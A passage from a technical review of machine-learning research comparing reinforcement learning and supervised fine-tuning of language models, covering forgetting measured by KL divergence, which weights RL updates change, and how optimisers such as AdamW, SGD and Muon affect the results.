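Shenfeld and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on the same prompts, using a correct-or-incorrect reward and no KL penalty for GRPO. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. For each task, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the ones that had the best trade-off between the new task and older skills. As the new skill improved, scores on older tasks hardly changed with GRPO but fell with supervised fine-tuning,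 most sharply after training on mathematics.

To see what predicted this forgetting, the researchers built a small task that they could train to convergence. Given a picture of a handwritten digit, a network had to output any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 4. They measured forgetting as the network's loss of accuracy on pictures of clothing. For each measure of change, the table shows how much of the variation in forgetting a quadratic fit explained.

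| Measure of change during training | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π) | 96% |
| Reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref) | 93% |
| Total variation distance | 80% |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 58% |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 34% |

Here π_ref is the model before fine-tuning. In the language models, forward KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. These results favour describing a trained model by its probabilities instead of its weights, because large weight changes sometimes caused no forgetting and small ones sometimes caused it.

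The theorem, however, minimises the reverse KL. The forward KL is infinite for any policy that gives zero probability to a response the starting model could give. The two measures can still rank unfinished runs the same way. When C's probability is 0.01 in the example, both are lower for the natural gradient (0.31 reverse and 0.78 forward) than for the ordinary gradient (0.38 and 0.86).

Two further tests separate the effect of the answers' source from the effect of the update rule. On the chemistry questions, a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while SimPO, which trained on fixed pairs of correct and incorrect answers, behaved like supervised fine-tuning. So the advantage came from on-policy data, not from making wrong answers less likely. In the digit task, supervised training retained even more old knowledge than reinforcement learning when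 the supervised labels came from the correct distribution closest to the original model. Supervised training on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning also matched the trade-off of reinforcement learning.

Supervised fine-tuning therefore does not inherently cause forgetting. Its labels in the mathematics task came from a different model, DeepSeek R1, and may have been far from what Qwen would have written. The results are good evidence that sampling from the current policy keeps a model closer to its start than training on another model's answers. They do not establish that GRPO reaches the closest optimum, and the digit task suggests it does not. All the rewards came from checkable tasks, so the experiments do not show whether the same holds for rewards learned from human preferences.

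### Which weights reinforcement learning changes

A second line of research looks for selection in the weights. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Between 36% and 92% of the stored weights were identical afterwards, compared with 0.6% to 19% after supervised fine-tuning. In the best-controlled comparison, two models trained from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached similar mathematics scores, but reinforcement learning left 68.3% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 18.8% unchanged.

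Different training runs also tended to change the same weights. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues compared five runs with different data and algorithms in one block of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in at least one. This overlap averaged 0.58 for one attention matrix, whereas independent random changes would have given 0.43.

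They explain the pattern with three "gates":

- **A limit on movement.** Each on-policy update changes the policy's probabilities only slightly, even without a KL penalty.
- **The geometry of the pretrained model.** Any weight matrix is a sum of simple patterns of different strengths, and the strongest are its *principal directions*. The theory holds that updates avoid these directions, because moving along them would change the model's behaviour sharply.
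- **Numerical precision.** The bfloat16 format rounds away small changes to large weights. Adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves the stored value the same, but adding it to a weight of 0.01 does not.

To test the second gate, they rotated or reordered parts of a model's weight matrices without changing its outputs. The overlap between runs fell to chance in the altered layers and stayed high in the others. When they trained only about 70% of the weights, chosen for being small or outside the principal directions, the run closely followed the full one and reached similar accuracy. Training only the principal half gave the worst result.

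A test with adapters supported the same conclusion. PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts from the principal directions, did not clearly outperform ordinary LoRA and often collapsed earlier at high learning rates.

### Objections to the three-gate account

The unchanged weights are partly an effect of the number format used to store them. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in the more precise float32 format, performance was identical but the unchanged weights disappeared. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues accept this and say the real finding is that the larger changes occur in stable locations. That finding is more modest, since an overlap of 0.58 against 0.43 means much of the pattern still varies between runs.

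According to the paper's subtitle, RL "provably" avoids the principal directions, but the theorems only bound how far a small update can rotate those directions or change their strength. A supervised update of the same size would satisfy the same bounds, so the theorems cannot explain why one method would avoid the directions and the other target them. That part of the argument relies on measurements. The researchers used the principal weights as a substitute for curvature (how sharply behaviour changes in each direction), which would have taken too much computation to measure.

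The rotation test is also weaker than it looks if the researchers compared the matrices entry by entry. Rotating a matrix moves the same functional change to different entries, so the overlap would fall even if training changed the model's behaviour in the same way. The experiments with restricted weights are better evidence because they show an effect on learning.

### Replacing Adam

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that the choice of optimiser affects which solution a network reaches. They trained small networks on three versions of a digit-recognition task in sequence. Networks trained with Shampoo, an optimiser that accounts for interactions between weights, forgot less than those trained with AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay. The result shows that the effect is possible, though in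 a setting far from preference training.

In *Do We Need Adam?* (2026), Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues tested four optimisers in reinforcement learning with checkable answers. SGD follows only the current gradient. Momentum adds an average of past gradients, and RMSProp adapts the step size for each weight. AdamW does both. The table gives their average scores for Qwen3-8B on six tests, at two limits on answer length, after GRPO on mathematics problems.

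| Optimiser | Weights unchanged | Score, 3,000 tokens | Score, 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 91.30% | 55.6 | 69.5 |
| RMSProp | 86.47% | 57.5 | 71.1 |
| SGD | 99.99% | 55.8 | 70.0 |
| SGD with momentum | 99.99% | 47.1 | 67.3 |

AdamW changed almost 9% of the weights and SGD only 0.01%, yet their scores were nearly equal. The two versions of SGD changed equally few weights, but their scores differed by 8.7 points with short answers. Much of that difference came from two competitions with only 30 problems each, so it may be noise. With PPO, AdamW and SGD also had comparable scores, and SGD again changed far fewer weights. The share of weights that change therefore depends on the optimiser as well as on reinforcement learning, which complicates the three-gate account.

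Training can still favor one optimal policy over another when both get the same score. In the example with two correct answers, a policy that always answers A and one that answers A six times in seven and B otherwise both score 100%. Researchers would have to compare the policies' probabilities or the variety of their answers to detect the difference.

The coding results of Mukherjee and colleagues hint at such a difference. With one attempt per problem, Qwen3-1.7B scored an average of 8.7 points higher after training with SGD than with AdamW. With ten attempts, the advantage shrank to 1.6 points. The two models could solve nearly the same problems, but the SGD-trained model solved them more reliably. This is weak evidence because the published scores have no error bars for repeated training runs.

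### Conflicting results with Muon

Muon changes the update more radically by treating the update to each weight matrix as a combination of patterns and giving them all roughly equal strength. *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining* and later work disagree about whether this suits reinforcement learning.

*Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining* (2026) reports that Muon failed in all eight combinations of two algorithms, two Qwen3 models and two mathematics datasets. Accuracy stayed near zero and often fell below the starting model's. The paper attributes this to noise in policy gradients, because Muon amplifies the noisy patterns until they are as strong as the informative ones. A modified optimiser called Pion, which suppresses the weak patterns, learned faster than AdamW, while a version that suppresses the strong patterns failed.

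In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026) found no such collapse with GRPO on the same two sizes of Qwen3. They chose a learning rate for each optimiser and ran three random seeds. On the MATH-500 test, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 77.8% with AdamW and 78.2% with Muon, and differences in forgetting were generally within the variation between seeds. Muon's best learning rate was two to four times AdamW's in GRPO, but generally equal to or lower than AdamW's in supervised fine-tuning, so comparing the optimisers at rates carried over from another stage can be misleading.

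The two papers used different implementations and settings, so both results can be correct. A collapse at one setting is evidence that Muon can be fragile, but the tuned comparison is better evidence of which policies the two optimisers reach when both work.

A difference in step size can also look like a difference between optimisers. Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?*, trained small Qwen2.5 models to complete simulated household tasks. With one algorithm, Muon raised the late-training success rate of a 0.5-billion-parameter model from 29.0% to 54.6%. But its updates to the main weight matrices were 3.53 times as large as AdamW's. When the researchers matched the update sizes, the gain disappeared.

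Supervised fine-tuning provides a partial contrast. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, found that switching a model from Adam to Muon disrupted its earlier knowledge, and that stronger updates disrupted it more. Zhao and colleagues also saw less forgetting when the optimiser stayed the same, but final test scores did not consistently improve. In their reinforcement learning runs, forgetting was more closely related to forward KL than to the choice of optimiser, as in the experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues. In all four model settings, the optimiser that produced the lower forward KL also led to less forgetting on average, although most differences were small.

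### Learned rewards and near ties

None of these optimiser comparisons used rewards learned from human preferences. The closest evidence comes from Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, who examined the weights of two Llama 3 8B models trained for instruction following, one with DPO and one with SimPO. In both models, training hardly rotated the principal directions and tended to change weights other than the principal ones, as reinforcement learning does.

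This extends the pattern to preference training but weakens the explanation for it, because neither loss uses the on-policy gradient that the first gate depends on. It also suggests that methods with similar weight changes can differ in how much forgetting they cause. SimPO changed the weights here much as reinforcement learning does, but it made the chemistry model forget about as much as supervised fine-tuning did. This contrast is only suggestive because the models and data were different.

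A learned reward model gives graded scores, so exact ties between responses are rare, but near ties can have the same effect in a run of limited length. Suppose B's reward in the example is 1 and A's is 0.99. Without a penalty, the only optimal policy always answers B. But ordinary gradient ascent still begins by raising A's logit faster than B's, at 0.178 compared with 0.031, because A is six times as likely. The natural gradient lowers the ratio of A to B from the start, but only by 1% per unit of training time, so B needs about 180 units to catch up. If training stops before then, both methods return a policy that prefers A because the starting model did.
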